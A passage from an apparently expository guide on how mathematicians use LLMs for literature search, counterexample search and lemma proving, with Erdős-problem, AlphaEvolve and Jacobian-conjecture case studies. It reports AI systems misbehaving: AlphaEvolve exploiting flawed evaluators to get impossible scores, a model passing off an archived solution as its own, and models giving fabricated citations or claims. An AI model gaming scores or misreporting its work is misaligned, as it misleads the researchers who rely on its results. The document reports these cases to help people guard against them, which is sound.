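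The builders of TheoremSearch ran this test themselves, on a small set of queries mostly from algebraic geometry, analysis and differential equations. The gap between TheoremSearch's 50 successes and Gemini's 30 is probably too large to be chance, but newer LLMs may have narrowed it. The queries may also have been easier than real ones, because the people who wrote them already knew the theorems, whereas a researcher usually doesn't know whether the result exists or how its author phrased it. On the other hand, finding an equally useful theorem in another paper did not count as a success.

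Better descriptions would probably help. In a smaller test on 7,356 statements, the right theorem was in the first 20 results for 73.7% of queries when DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the descriptions and for 84.2% when Claude Opus 4.5 did. In the main test, even the best configuration missed more than half of the theorems, though all of them were in the database.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems in October 2025

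Erdős left his questions scattered across hundreds of papers, and the answers are just as scattered. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 and presented it to other students as a beautiful question. He eventually found a solution in a 1976 paper titled "On a problem of P. Erdős".

In October 2025 Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the web page for problem 339, and it found a published solution on the first query. Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed the problem in a 100-page paper with many others, and about 700 later works cite that paper. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that on 12 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that the model was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" the problem by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier.

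Sawhney and Sellke then ran a similar search on every problem the database listed as open. Sellke announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them and significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into a claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and Weil deleted the post.

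Weil's post was false as a claim about proving theorems, because mathematicians had already solved all ten problems. But some of the criticism went too far. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. That is a fair reading of Weil's words, but in the experiment itself Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 for published solutions, and it gave them references. They found these generally accurate and easy to check. They saw no case in which GPT-5 pretended to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes exaggerated partial progress.

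The experiment succeeded as a literature search, and some of the ten solutions were very hard to find. Problem 1043 is whether a region in the complex plane defined by a polynomial always has a projection of length at most 2 onto some line. Christian Pommerenke had answered it in 1961 in a brief remark between two theorems. The reviewer for MathSciNet, the standard database of reviews of mathematics papers, missed the remark, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

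Nobody knows how many other problems on the list had published solutions at the time, so the ten successes don't give a success rate. The search missed some, including Problem 333, which was still listed as open two months later although Erdős himself had published the theorem that settles it.

### Gemini and 700 open Erdős problems

In January 2026 Google DeepMind published a larger study of the same database, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026). The study used Aletheia, a Gemini-based agent that writes, checks and revises proofs, on 700 problems marked open. An AI verifier discarded the answers that looked wrong. Mathematicians reviewed the rest, shortlisted 27 and ended with 13 that answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

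| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that the AI verifier passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that the mathematicians graded | 200 |
| Flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |
| Of these, already in the literature | 9 |
| Of these, seemingly new | 4 |

More than two thirds of the graded answers were wrong even though an AI verifier had passed them. Another 50 were correct but answered a different question from the one intended, usually because the wording in the database allowed an easier reading. Sometimes the error was in Erdős's own papers. He posed problem 75 in several of them, and Aletheia solved a flawed version that appears in one. Such errors are a reason to look up the original statement of a problem, preferably in more than one place, before searching for its solution.

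Of the nine results already in the literature, Aletheia found and cited the published solution for five. For the other four it produced a proof, and people later discovered that the result or its proof was not new. Two of the four results that seem new settle only one part of a problem. The paper's full text lists four new results and nine old ones, but its abstract and *From Solvers to Research* give five and eight. The survey warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proving theorems. The 13 include solutions that Aletheia only looked up, and the 700 include problems that were never really open.

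Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They also found that checking the literature was the hardest part of the work. Nine of their 13 correct answers were not new. The proportion would probably be lower for famous conjectures, since many people would know if one had been solved. But anyone who gets a correct AI proof for a little-known problem should start by assuming that the result is already in print.

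On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a GPT-5.2 proof for Erdős problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem an LLM had solved on its own. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper by Erdős and Donald Newman that had already solved it. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature search. The other user, a member of the DeepMind team, knew of the paper because Aletheia had already found it.

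People who curate lists of open problems also sometimes mistake solved problems for open ones. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems for testing AI systems, initially included a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list of problems in group theory. The curators removed it after a second review found the answer in the literature.

### Citation errors and how to catch them

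Searching for the exact title exposes hallucinated references, but people still publish them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that by August 2025 the rate of non-existent citations had reached 2.2% in manuscripts that arXiv rejected, compared with about 0.5% in those it accepted. The study also estimated that 78.8% of non-existent citations get past arXiv's moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. arXiv now penalises authors for hallucinated references.

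The other measurements come from computer science. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one hallucinated reference at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of one conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Its hand check of 464 suspicious references found only 30 that were clearly made up, so a reference that fails an automatic lookup is worth checking but may still be real.

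None of these studies gives separate results for mathematics or measures how often an LLM hallucinates a reference when a mathematician asks for one. The only evidence on such hallucinations comes from individual reports. Gowers wrote in late 2025 that GPT-5 rarely hallucinated references. When it did give him a non-existent paper, by an author who had written on closely related topics, he complained, and it named a real paper that contained the result he wanted but gave the wrong authors. Thomas Bitoun, a professor in Shanghai, had failed to trace the source of a conjecture attributed to Jean-Pierre Serre, even by asking experts. He found it using Gemini, but the same answer included a made-up reference. Searching for the supposed author and topic is therefore worthwhile before discarding a bad citation, as is checking every citation in an answer even when the first one is right.

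Errors are harder to notice when a citation is only partly wrong. For problem 1105, Aletheia cited a real manuscript by Long-Tu Yuan with made-up publication details. The work had not appeared in any journal, so the citation could mislead a reader into thinking that referees had checked the proof.

A more serious error is to credit a real paper with a stronger theorem than it proves. For problem 652, Aletheia needed a bound on the number of incidences between points and circles, meaning pairs where the point lies on the circle. János Pach and Micha Sharir proved such a bound for families of curves. With m points and n curves, its main term is

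m^(k/(2k−1)) · n^((2k−2)/(2k−1))

where k is a number such that only a limited number of curves in the family pass through any k points. Two points determine a line, so k is 2 for lines and both exponents are 2/3. It takes three points to determine a circle, so k is 3 and the exponents are 3/5 and 4/5. Aletheia cited the theorem with both exponents equal to 2/3, which would be right for lines but is too strong for circles. For a million points and a million circles the correct main term is 10^8.4, about two and a half times the 10^8 that Aletheia's version gives. It also attributed the result to a 1992 paper in which Feng and colleagues could find no such theorem. The proof still worked once they put in the right exponents, but another proof might not have survived the correction. Nobody could have caught this by checking that Pach and Sharir exist and write about incidences. It takes reading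 the theorem and substituting the values from the problem at hand.

An argument that drops a hypothesis can't always be repaired. Problem 1040 has two parts, both about polynomials whose roots lie in a given infinite set. Aletheia answered the first part correctly, but its argument for the second failed because it relied on a recent paper that settles the question only under additional assumptions about the set. It helps to copy the theorem from the paper word for word and write next to each hypothesis why it holds in the new setting. If any hypothesis can't be justified, the citation doesn't support the claim.

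### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing makes it more likely that a result is new, but how much more depends on how good the search was. Let q be the probability, before searching, that the result is already in the literature, and let r be the probability that the search would find it if it were. After an empty search, the probability that the result is in the literature anyway is

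q(1 − r) / (1 − qr)

Suppose there is an even chance that someone has already proved the result, so q is 0.5. TheoremSearch found 45% of the theorems in its test, and if r is 0.45, the chance is still 35% after one search finds nothing. With a search that finds 90% of existing results, it falls to 9%. A second search with another tool helps, but less than the formula predicts if both tools tend to miss the same papers.

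Nearly everything in TheoremSearch comes from arXiv, which began in 1991, and the papers that solved problems 333, 490, 515 and 1043 all appeared before then. An LLM with web access can find some older work, but only what is online in a form it can read, so asking a specialist is still worthwhile for older subjects.

Bloom, Tao and others have started to list problems on the Erdős problems site for which GPT-5 and other LLMs found no published solution. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate" that the answer probably isn't in print. It is much weaker than the certificate a counterexample provides, but it becomes more convincing as more people search and fail. When Barreto and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728 in January 2026, the site's users looked for earlier work and found none. Even so, Liu describes the problem as minor and says it could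 be solved with known methods.

### Known proofs without their source

An LLM can also give a mathematician a known proof without citing its source. Bubeck and colleagues report that this happened to two experienced researchers, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan.

Their question was about cliques, which are sets of points in which every pair is joined by an edge. They wanted to know the fewest graphs one can choose on n points so that every clique with at least two points shares an odd number of edges with at least one of the chosen graphs. For three points, one graph is enough. It is the triangle, which shares one edge with each two-point clique and three with the three-point clique. A simple random construction shows that about n graphs always suffice, and the researchers asked GPT-5 whether fewer would do.

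At first GPT-5 kept answering n. It gave several faulty arguments and falsely stated that one of the two researchers had asked the question on a web forum and received that answer. When they challenged it, it produced a short, correct proof that at least n/2 graphs, rounded down, are necessary. The researchers then found, without GPT-5, a construction that matches this bound exactly, which settled a question they had been curious about for years. They soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same answer on arXiv nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his.

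This can happen because an LLM doesn't keep a record of where it learned each argument, so it may reproduce a proof without naming its author. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". For each proof they suspected, they searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to see whether it had opened the published solution. The logs can't show whether the solution was in the training data.

Two of their cases turned out differently. Problem 1089 is to find how many points in a high-dimensional space are needed to guarantee a given number of different distances. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had solved it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had posed it. Aletheia never opened that paper, but it repeatedly mentioned the 1983 sequel, which has an almost identical title. Feng and colleagues think it very likely that Aletheia had learned the answer in training. Following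 the sequel's citations to the first paper would have revealed the existing solution.

After the DeepMind paper appeared, Wouter van Doorn, an active member of the Erdős problems site, noticed that Aletheia's construction for problem 935 was the same as one he had posted on the page for problem 367 in November 2025. According to the logs, Aletheia had not opened that page, and he had posted the comment after the model's training data ended. Aletheia had therefore found the construction independently, but after van Doorn.

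Most users can't inspect the training data, and many can't see full logs, so they have to look for the source themselves. The best time to search is after the model has produced a proof, because its key step gives them something new to search for. It also helps to ask a fresh session what is known about the question instead of asking for a proof. When GPT-5 Pro was asked about Guruswami and Gopalan's question in this way, it gave the answer, sketched the proof and cited the theorem in Alon's paper by number.

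## Searching for counterexamples and examples

When a literature search finds no answer, the next question is whether the claim is true. If the claim concerns objects that a computer can list or build, such as finite sets, graphs, matrices or polynomials, the computer can help by searching for a counterexample. The same methods can also find examples, such as a large set with a property that a mathematician wants to show is possible.

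### From a claim to a test

One claim to test against examples is that a finite set of whole numbers never has more sums than differences. The sums are all the numbers a + b with a and b in the set, and the differences are all the numbers a − b. The claim sounds plausible because a + b equals b + a, while a − b and b − a differ unless a = b. The set {0, 1, 3}, for example, has six sums and seven differences.

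First, the mathematician writes the claim as a test that a program can run. Here the program takes a set, counts its distinct sums and differences, and reports whether there are more sums. An LLM can write this in seconds. The mathematician should still compare the program with the claim, one hypothesis at a time, and run it on a case with a known answer, such as {0, 1, 3}.

The second step is to choose where to search. The numbers from 0 to 14 have 32,768 subsets, and a laptop can test them all in seconds. The numbers from 0 to 29 have over a billion. For ranges slightly larger than that, a program has to pick sets at random or consider only sets with some structure, such as symmetry.

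The search through the smaller range finds {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14}. Its 26 sums are all the integers from 0 to 28 except 1, 20 and 27. Its 25 differences are all the integers from −14 to 14 except ±6 and ±13. The set has more sums than differences, so the claim is false.

The next step is to confirm the find by hand, as here, or with a separately written program that uses exact arithmetic. This matters most when the object contains decimals, because computers usually round them. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), a project on control theory, a calculation with rounded logarithms gave a bound of 10,000 steps where exact arithmetic requires 10,001. The project now recomputes every such bound exactly. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) uses a method that works for many inequalities. It rounds the numerical solution to fractions,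 recomputes everything from those fractions, and replaces each logarithm with a fraction chosen so that the error cannot make a false inequality appear true. Later work has improved on the paper's bound, but the method is still sound.

The last step is to simplify the example and explain why it works. Without the 4, the set above is symmetric, because 0 pairs with 14, 2 with 12, 3 with 11 and 7 with itself. A symmetric set always has equally many sums and differences. Putting the 4 back adds one new sum, 8 = 4 + 4, and no new difference. This explanation is more useful than the set itself because it suggests how to build others, by starting from a symmetric set and adding a number.

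### Search programs written by an LLM

The simplest way to search with an LLM is to have it write a search program, run it, read the output and try again. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) records one such search in unusual detail. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, had spent several weeks on a problem about m³ points, each labelled with three digits i, j and k from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave each point, each raising a different digit by 1, with m − 1 going back to 0. The problem is to divide the arrows into three groups so that each group forms a single loop through all the points. Knuth had solved it for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for m from 4 to 16. They wanted a rule that works for every m above 2.

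Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 and told it to update a log file after every program it ran. It found a rule for odd m in 31 attempts, which took about an hour. The first attempt tried simple formulas. The second was a brute-force search for m = 3, which was hopeless because there are 6²⁷, or about 10²¹, ways to assign the arrows. At the fifteenth attempt it grouped the points by s, the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m. Every arrow leads from one group to the next, and a search that used this structure solved m = 3 in a tenth of a second. Random search then found solutions for particular sizes but no general rule. At the thirtieth attempt Claude went back to a solution it had found ten attempts earlier and noticed that, within each group, the choice depended on only one digit. That gave the rule. For the first loop it is:

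- If s = 0, raise i when j = m − 1, and otherwise raise k.
- If s is between 0 and m − 1, raise k when i = m − 1, and otherwise raise j.
- If s = m − 1, raise k when i = 0, and otherwise raise j.

Stappers tested the program for every odd m from 3 to 101, and it worked each time. These tests couldn't show that it works for larger m, so Knuth wrote a proof for all odd m. He also found that small cases can be misleading. For m = 3 there are 11,502 loops through all the points, and he had a recipe for extending any of them to larger odd m. The recipe works at m = 5 for 1,012 of them, but 16 of these fail at m = 7. The other 996 work for every odd m.

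The search needed a lot of supervision. Stappers had to restart it after errors, which lost some results, and keep reminding Claude to update the log. For even m, Claude got stuck and eventually could no longer write working programs. It did better after Stappers suggested a standard constraint solver, which found solutions for individual sizes within seconds. Another of Knuth's friends, Ho Boon Suan, then used GPT-5.3 Codex to find a rule for even m from 8 upwards, and GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a 14-page proof of it.

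### Evolutionary search

A yes-or-no test doesn't tell a program whether it is getting closer. A score does. For sums and differences, one natural score for a set A is

log(|A + A| / |A|) / log(|A − A| / |A|)

where |A|, |A + A| and |A − A| are the numbers of elements, sums and differences. A score above 1 means there are more sums. The eight-number set above scores 1.034. A program can now change a set a little at a time and keep the changes that raise the score.

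Evolutionary search applies this idea to programs. The user writes an evaluator, which runs a candidate program, checks the object it produces and returns a score. The system starts with a few simple programs. It puts some of the better ones into a prompt, together with the user's advice, and an LLM writes modified versions. The evaluator scores these, and the best become the starting point for the next round. Searching among programs helps because many good mathematical objects, even enormous ones, have short descriptions.

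Google DeepMind published FunSearch in 2023. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), it was among the first LLM systems to get results on open problems, including larger cap sets, which are sets of points in a certain finite geometry with no three in a line. FunSearch evolved one function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of LLM outputs. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of outputs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source version to look for matrices that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding a forbidden pattern.

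*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the method, reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Most of the work used search mode, in which AlphaEvolve evolves programs that are themselves search methods. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one slow LLM call can lead to millions of quick trials. In generalizer mode, the program must work for every size n, and its score is an average over many sizes. This mode is harder, but its output can suggest a theorem.

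AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it in several. The table lists some of the improvements and two of the cases where it fell short.

| Problem | Best known | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Sums against differences (the score above) | 1.0598 | 1.1219 |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Points in a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
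| Differences against sums (a similar score, the other way round) | 1.2715 | about 1.21 |
| Longest ±1 sequence with discrepancy 2 | 1,160 | 380 |

The last row concerns sequences in which, for every d, the running total of every d-th term stays between −2 and 2. Mathematicians already knew that the maximum length is 1,160. For the grid, earlier researchers had guessed that 112 points were possible but had not found them after months of trying. AlphaEvolve found them in a few days, after the researchers using it told it that good solutions were probably almost symmetric, with most points near the edge.

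Advice like this made a big difference throughout the study. On one problem about point sets in a plane with q² points, AlphaEvolve first found sets of about q² − q log q points. The researchers then told it that smaller sets, of about q² − q^(3/2) points, were possible, without explaining how to construct them, and it soon found them. Subject experts consistently got better results than other users. Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average, and on one easy problem the cheapest model beat the published bound for a few dollars.

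AI searches have been much less successful on famous conjectures. Georgiev and colleagues looked for counterexamples to at least eight, including Crouzeix's conjecture on matrices and Sidorenko's on graphs, and found none.

### How programs exploit a flawed score

In evolutionary search, the evaluator's score is often easiest to raise by exploiting a mistake in the evaluator. The first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted was to find a function with a certain integral property. The evaluator approximated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve kept finding wildly irregular functions for which the approximation failed and gave impossibly high scores. The researchers would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width.

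A second flaw was mathematical. The task was to find the smallest possible triangle density in a large graph for every edge density, which is the share of pairs of points that the graph joins. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs, the evaluator plotted each graph as a point and joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and the score rewarded a small area under the lines. But the true curve bulges above such lines. For example, a graph with edge density 1/2 can have triangle density 0, and one with edge density 2/3 can have triangle density 2/9. At edge density 0.6, the line between these two points gives a triangle density of 0.133, but the true minimum is about 0.142. AlphaEvolve chose its graphs to cut off as much of the bulge as possible, so it scored better than the true optimum. The researchers fixed this by replacing the straight lines with bounds they could prove.

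Other studies report similar problems. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) looked for a quantity that falls at each step of a procedure for smoothing out singular shapes. Early programs counted the pieces the procedure had created so far. That count rises at every step, so its negative falls whatever the shape. In a pilot run for *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, the model found an earlier run's best solution in an archive and returned it as its own proposal.

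The score should also change gradually. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) warns that without a smooth score the search tends to stagnate or exploit loopholes. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for infinite cylinders that all touch one another, measuring how far each pair was from touching worked better than counting the touching pairs would have. They also required the contacts to lie inside a fixed box, because the search could otherwise have exploited rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders. A simple safeguard is to check the best object from every run with a slower, exact program that the search never uses.

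### Asking a model for the object: the Jacobian conjecture

The third method is to ask a reasoning model to prove or refute the claim and, if it finds a refutation, to give an explicit counterexample and a script that checks it. The mathematician should supply the exact statement and not imply that the claim is true. This method suits problems where blind search has no chance of succeeding, such as the Jacobian conjecture.

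Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, credit the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question that led Alpöge and Claude Fable to the counterexample. It is a map that sends a point (x, y, z) to (f₁, f₂, f₃), where

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

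To refute the conjecture, the map must send two points to the same place and its Jacobian determinant must be a non-zero constant. The first part is arithmetic. At (0, 0, −1/4) every term except z vanishes, so the image is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) has the same image too.

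The determinant combines the nine partial derivatives of the map. A computer algebra system can calculate it from a few lines of code, as Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* shows. There is also a short way by hand. Where x is not zero, let s = 1/x, r = y + 1/x and t = f₃. Substituting these into the formulas, and simplifying, gives

f₁ = r² + rs − tr³

f₂ = 4r + 2s − 3tr²

f₃ = t

By the chain rule, the determinant is the product of two simpler ones. The determinant of (f₁, f₂, f₃) with respect to (r, s, t) is

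2(2r + s − 3tr²) − r(4 − 6tr) = 2s = 2/x

and the determinant of (r, s, t) with respect to (x, y, z) is −x. Their product is −2. The determinant is a polynomial, so if it equals −2 wherever x is not zero, it equals −2 everywhere.

The new variables also show why the map is not invertible. For fixed t, the points (r² − tr³, 4r − 3tr²) trace a curve in the plane as r varies, with tangent direction (r, 2). The map goes to the point r on this curve and moves along the tangent line by an amount s. Several tangent lines can pass through one point, and each corresponds to a different input. When t = 0 the curve is a parabola, and two of its tangents pass through (−1/4, 0). They give the points with x = 1 and x = −1, and the third point has x = 0. The determinant never vanishes because the plane folds over itself only along the curve, where s = 0, and s = 1/x is never zero.

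Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits the tangent-line explanation to David Speyer, who gave it on 23 July, four days after Alpöge's announcement. Gao used this explanation to build further counterexamples in every dimension above two and checked them in exact rational arithmetic. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Tao's blog What's new, gives another explanation. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to write it as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one. The map is a disguised form of that multiplication, so it typically sends three points to one.

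Tao's post also explains why a blind search would probably have failed. The Jacobian determinant of a degree-seven map in three variables could have degree 18, so about 1,300 of its coefficients have to vanish, but the map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

### The unit-distance problem

The other famous disproof of 2026 is much harder to check. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n, meaning that for any ε > 0 it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that for some fixed ε > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter version of the proof and their reactions to it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

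The starting point is Erdős's example, a square grid. A circle of radius √5 around a grid point passes through 8 other grid points, a circle of radius √65 through 16, and a circle of radius √1105 through 32. Here 5, 65 = 5 × 13 and 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 are products of different primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, and multiplying by another such prime doubles the number of points on the circle. Shrinking the grid until the radius is 1 puts all these points at unit distance from the centre. But each new prime also makes the original circle bigger, so the grid needs more points, and the number of unit distances exceeds n by too small a factor to disprove the conjecture.

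Grid points correspond to the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The proof replaces these with the "whole numbers" of larger number systems, called number fields, while keeping the primes fixed. The short version needs only one prime, such as 101. In a suitable system of degree 2f, 101 splits into f pairs of factors. Each pair offers a choice, so the number of available unit steps grows exponentially with f, as does the number of points, n. The number of unit distances per point therefore grows as a fixed power of n, provided that other effects of enlarging the system don't cancel the gain. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich from the 1960s supplies an infinite sequence of systems in which these effects stay small enough.

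With the simple choices Alon and colleagues make, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. For n^ε to reach 2, n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Nobody can build such a set and count the distances, so specialists had to read the proof. OpenAI's researchers asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the number theory involved, and he was soon convinced. Litt's coauthor Victor Wang says that checking went smoothly because the argument takes only a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one.

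According to Bloom, nobody had found the counterexample because a good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős always believed, keep trying other number fields, and know enough of the theory to finish. Jacob Tsimerman, another author, had looked for a counterexample using number fields of bounded degree and failed. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. The model spent most of its reasoning on building a counterexample. Mathematicians who use an LLM on a conjecture should therefore ask for a disproof as well as a proof, even when the field firmly believes the conjecture.

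### Misreading the result of a search

A counterexample refutes only the statement tested, which may be stronger than the one that matters. Alpöge's map is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in dimension three, and adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives counterexamples in every higher dimension. But the conjecture is still open in dimension two (*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no three other vertices at the same distance from it. Ludwig Danzer found a counterexample, but the same question with four vertices in place of three is unsolved, and AlphaEvolve found no counterexample to it.

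Statements about what happens at very large sizes need particular care. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for sets of N numbers with few sums and few products, working modulo a prime. For primes near a billion it found sets that seemed to beat the best known growth rate, N^(3/2), but the gain came from the sets being fairly small and would not last as N grew.

As with a literature search, a failed search for a counterexample is weak evidence for a conjecture unless the search would probably have found one that existed. The discrepancy problem suggests that searches often miss what exists. AlphaEvolve stalled at a sequence of length 200 without help and reached 380 with a hint, although sequences of length 1,160 exist. A good way to judge a search is to run it first on a similar claim that is known to be false. A report of a failed search should also state the search's limits. For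 example, AlphaEvolve found no counterexample with up to 40 vertices to a conjecture of Erdős and Gyárfás about cycles in graphs, but this result doesn't cover larger graphs.

A failed search can still be informative when there is another reason to expect failure. AlphaEvolve found seven cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another, to within a tiny numerical error, but never came close with eight. Counting the equations also suggests that eight won't work, since eight cylinders have 26 adjustable quantities and 28 conditions, while seven have 22 and 21. In another case, a failed search revealed a mistake. Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which constants make a certain inequality about polynomials true, and asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that violate it for every other constant. It failed for some of them. The researchers realised that they had overlooked one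 of the hypotheses, and conjectured two stronger inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

Most failed searches never appear in print, so published successes make the tools look more reliable than they are. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the mathematicians who commented on the unit-distance proof, points out that the proof doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Georgiev and colleagues set a better example by reporting every problem they tried, however briefly. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) also reports a failed evolutionary search, for a better bound on the Korenblum constant, a number in complex analysis whose exact value is unknown. Over 100 generations, the system evaluated 103 programs. Fifteen failed, and the other 88 returned the starting bound because the LLM had made only cosmetic changes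 to the original program.

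## Proving bridging lemmas

When a search finds no counterexample, the mathematician plans a proof and can give its bridging lemmas to an LLM. LLMs have become good at proving them. In October 2026 the best system in First Proof, a series of tests on mathematicians' unpublished problems, solved nine of ten problems. The time saved still depends mostly on how long the proofs take to check.

### Choosing a lemma

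A suitable lemma is self-contained, meaning that a specialist could understand the statement without knowing the rest of the project. Before Pixton can ask an LLM a question, he often has to write out special definitions and conventions he has built up, and he may then wait up to three hours for an answer. He doesn't mind the writing, because it often clears up the question before he asks it.

The lemma should also be technical, so that known methods are probably enough to prove it. One of Pixton's examples is that any convex polytope can be split into simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents) without adding new corners. He was fairly sure this was true but had forgotten the standard argument. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems did best on problems that closely resembled results already in the literature.

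Finally, the lemma should be a claim that is either true or false. Sylvie Corteel and John Lentfer gave First Proof a more open-ended problem. It asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain numbers, meaning a description of what they count. Three of the four systems each gave a different correct interpretation. The referees found all three somewhat unnatural, so a mathematician who wanted a good description would have had to keep looking.

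### From the statement to a checked proof

One example is a problem from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov of ETH Zurich. Suppose a company's shareholders each attend a meeting independently with probability p. On average, those who attend hold a fraction p of the shares. For which values of p do they hold at least that fraction with probability at least p, however the shares are divided?

The mathematician begins by stating the lemma with every convention spelled out, because small changes can make a true claim false. Suppose three equal shareholders each attend a meeting independently with probability 1/3. The chance that at least a third of the shares are present is 19/27, or about 70%, because one person is enough. If the lemma says "more than a third" instead, two people have to come, and the chance falls to 7/27, or about 26%, which is less than 1/3. Some systems help with this step.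 *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind workbench of the same name that starts by asking the user questions. When a user wanted upper bounds for a geometry problem, it asked whether any new bound would do or whether the aim was to prove that a known bound is the best possible.

Next, the mathematician asks for a refutation. With three equal shareholders and p = 0.4, at least two have to attend. The chance of that is 3p² − 2p³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so the claim fails. The same example refutes the claim for every p between 1/3 and 1/2. Two equal shareholders refute it for every p between 1/2 and 1, because both have to attend and p² is less than p. The claim holds at 1/2 and at 1, so only the values up to 1/3 remain to be settled.

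Sucharit Sarkar and his coauthors spent two or three hours trying to prove that a kind of space they had defined never has two-dimensional holes. They then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. When First Proof included a version of this question, all four AI systems found counterexamples.

The third step is to ask for a proof. There is a short one when p = 1/k for some whole number k. Each shareholder goes to one of k rooms, chosen independently and with equal probability. The group in any one room then has the same distribution as the group at the meeting. Together the rooms hold all the shares, so at least one room holds at least 1/k of them. The k rooms' probabilities of holding that much therefore add up to at least 1. Since the rooms are alike, each probability is at least 1/k.

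The mathematician then checks the proof line by line. It helps to ask where the proof uses each hypothesis, because a proof that never uses one is either wrong or proves more than the lemma says. Here the proof needs k to be a whole number, so it doesn't cover p = 0.3. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) includes the same question about hypotheses in an AI workflow to find out how far known results extend, and reports new proofs or extensions for several Erdős problems.

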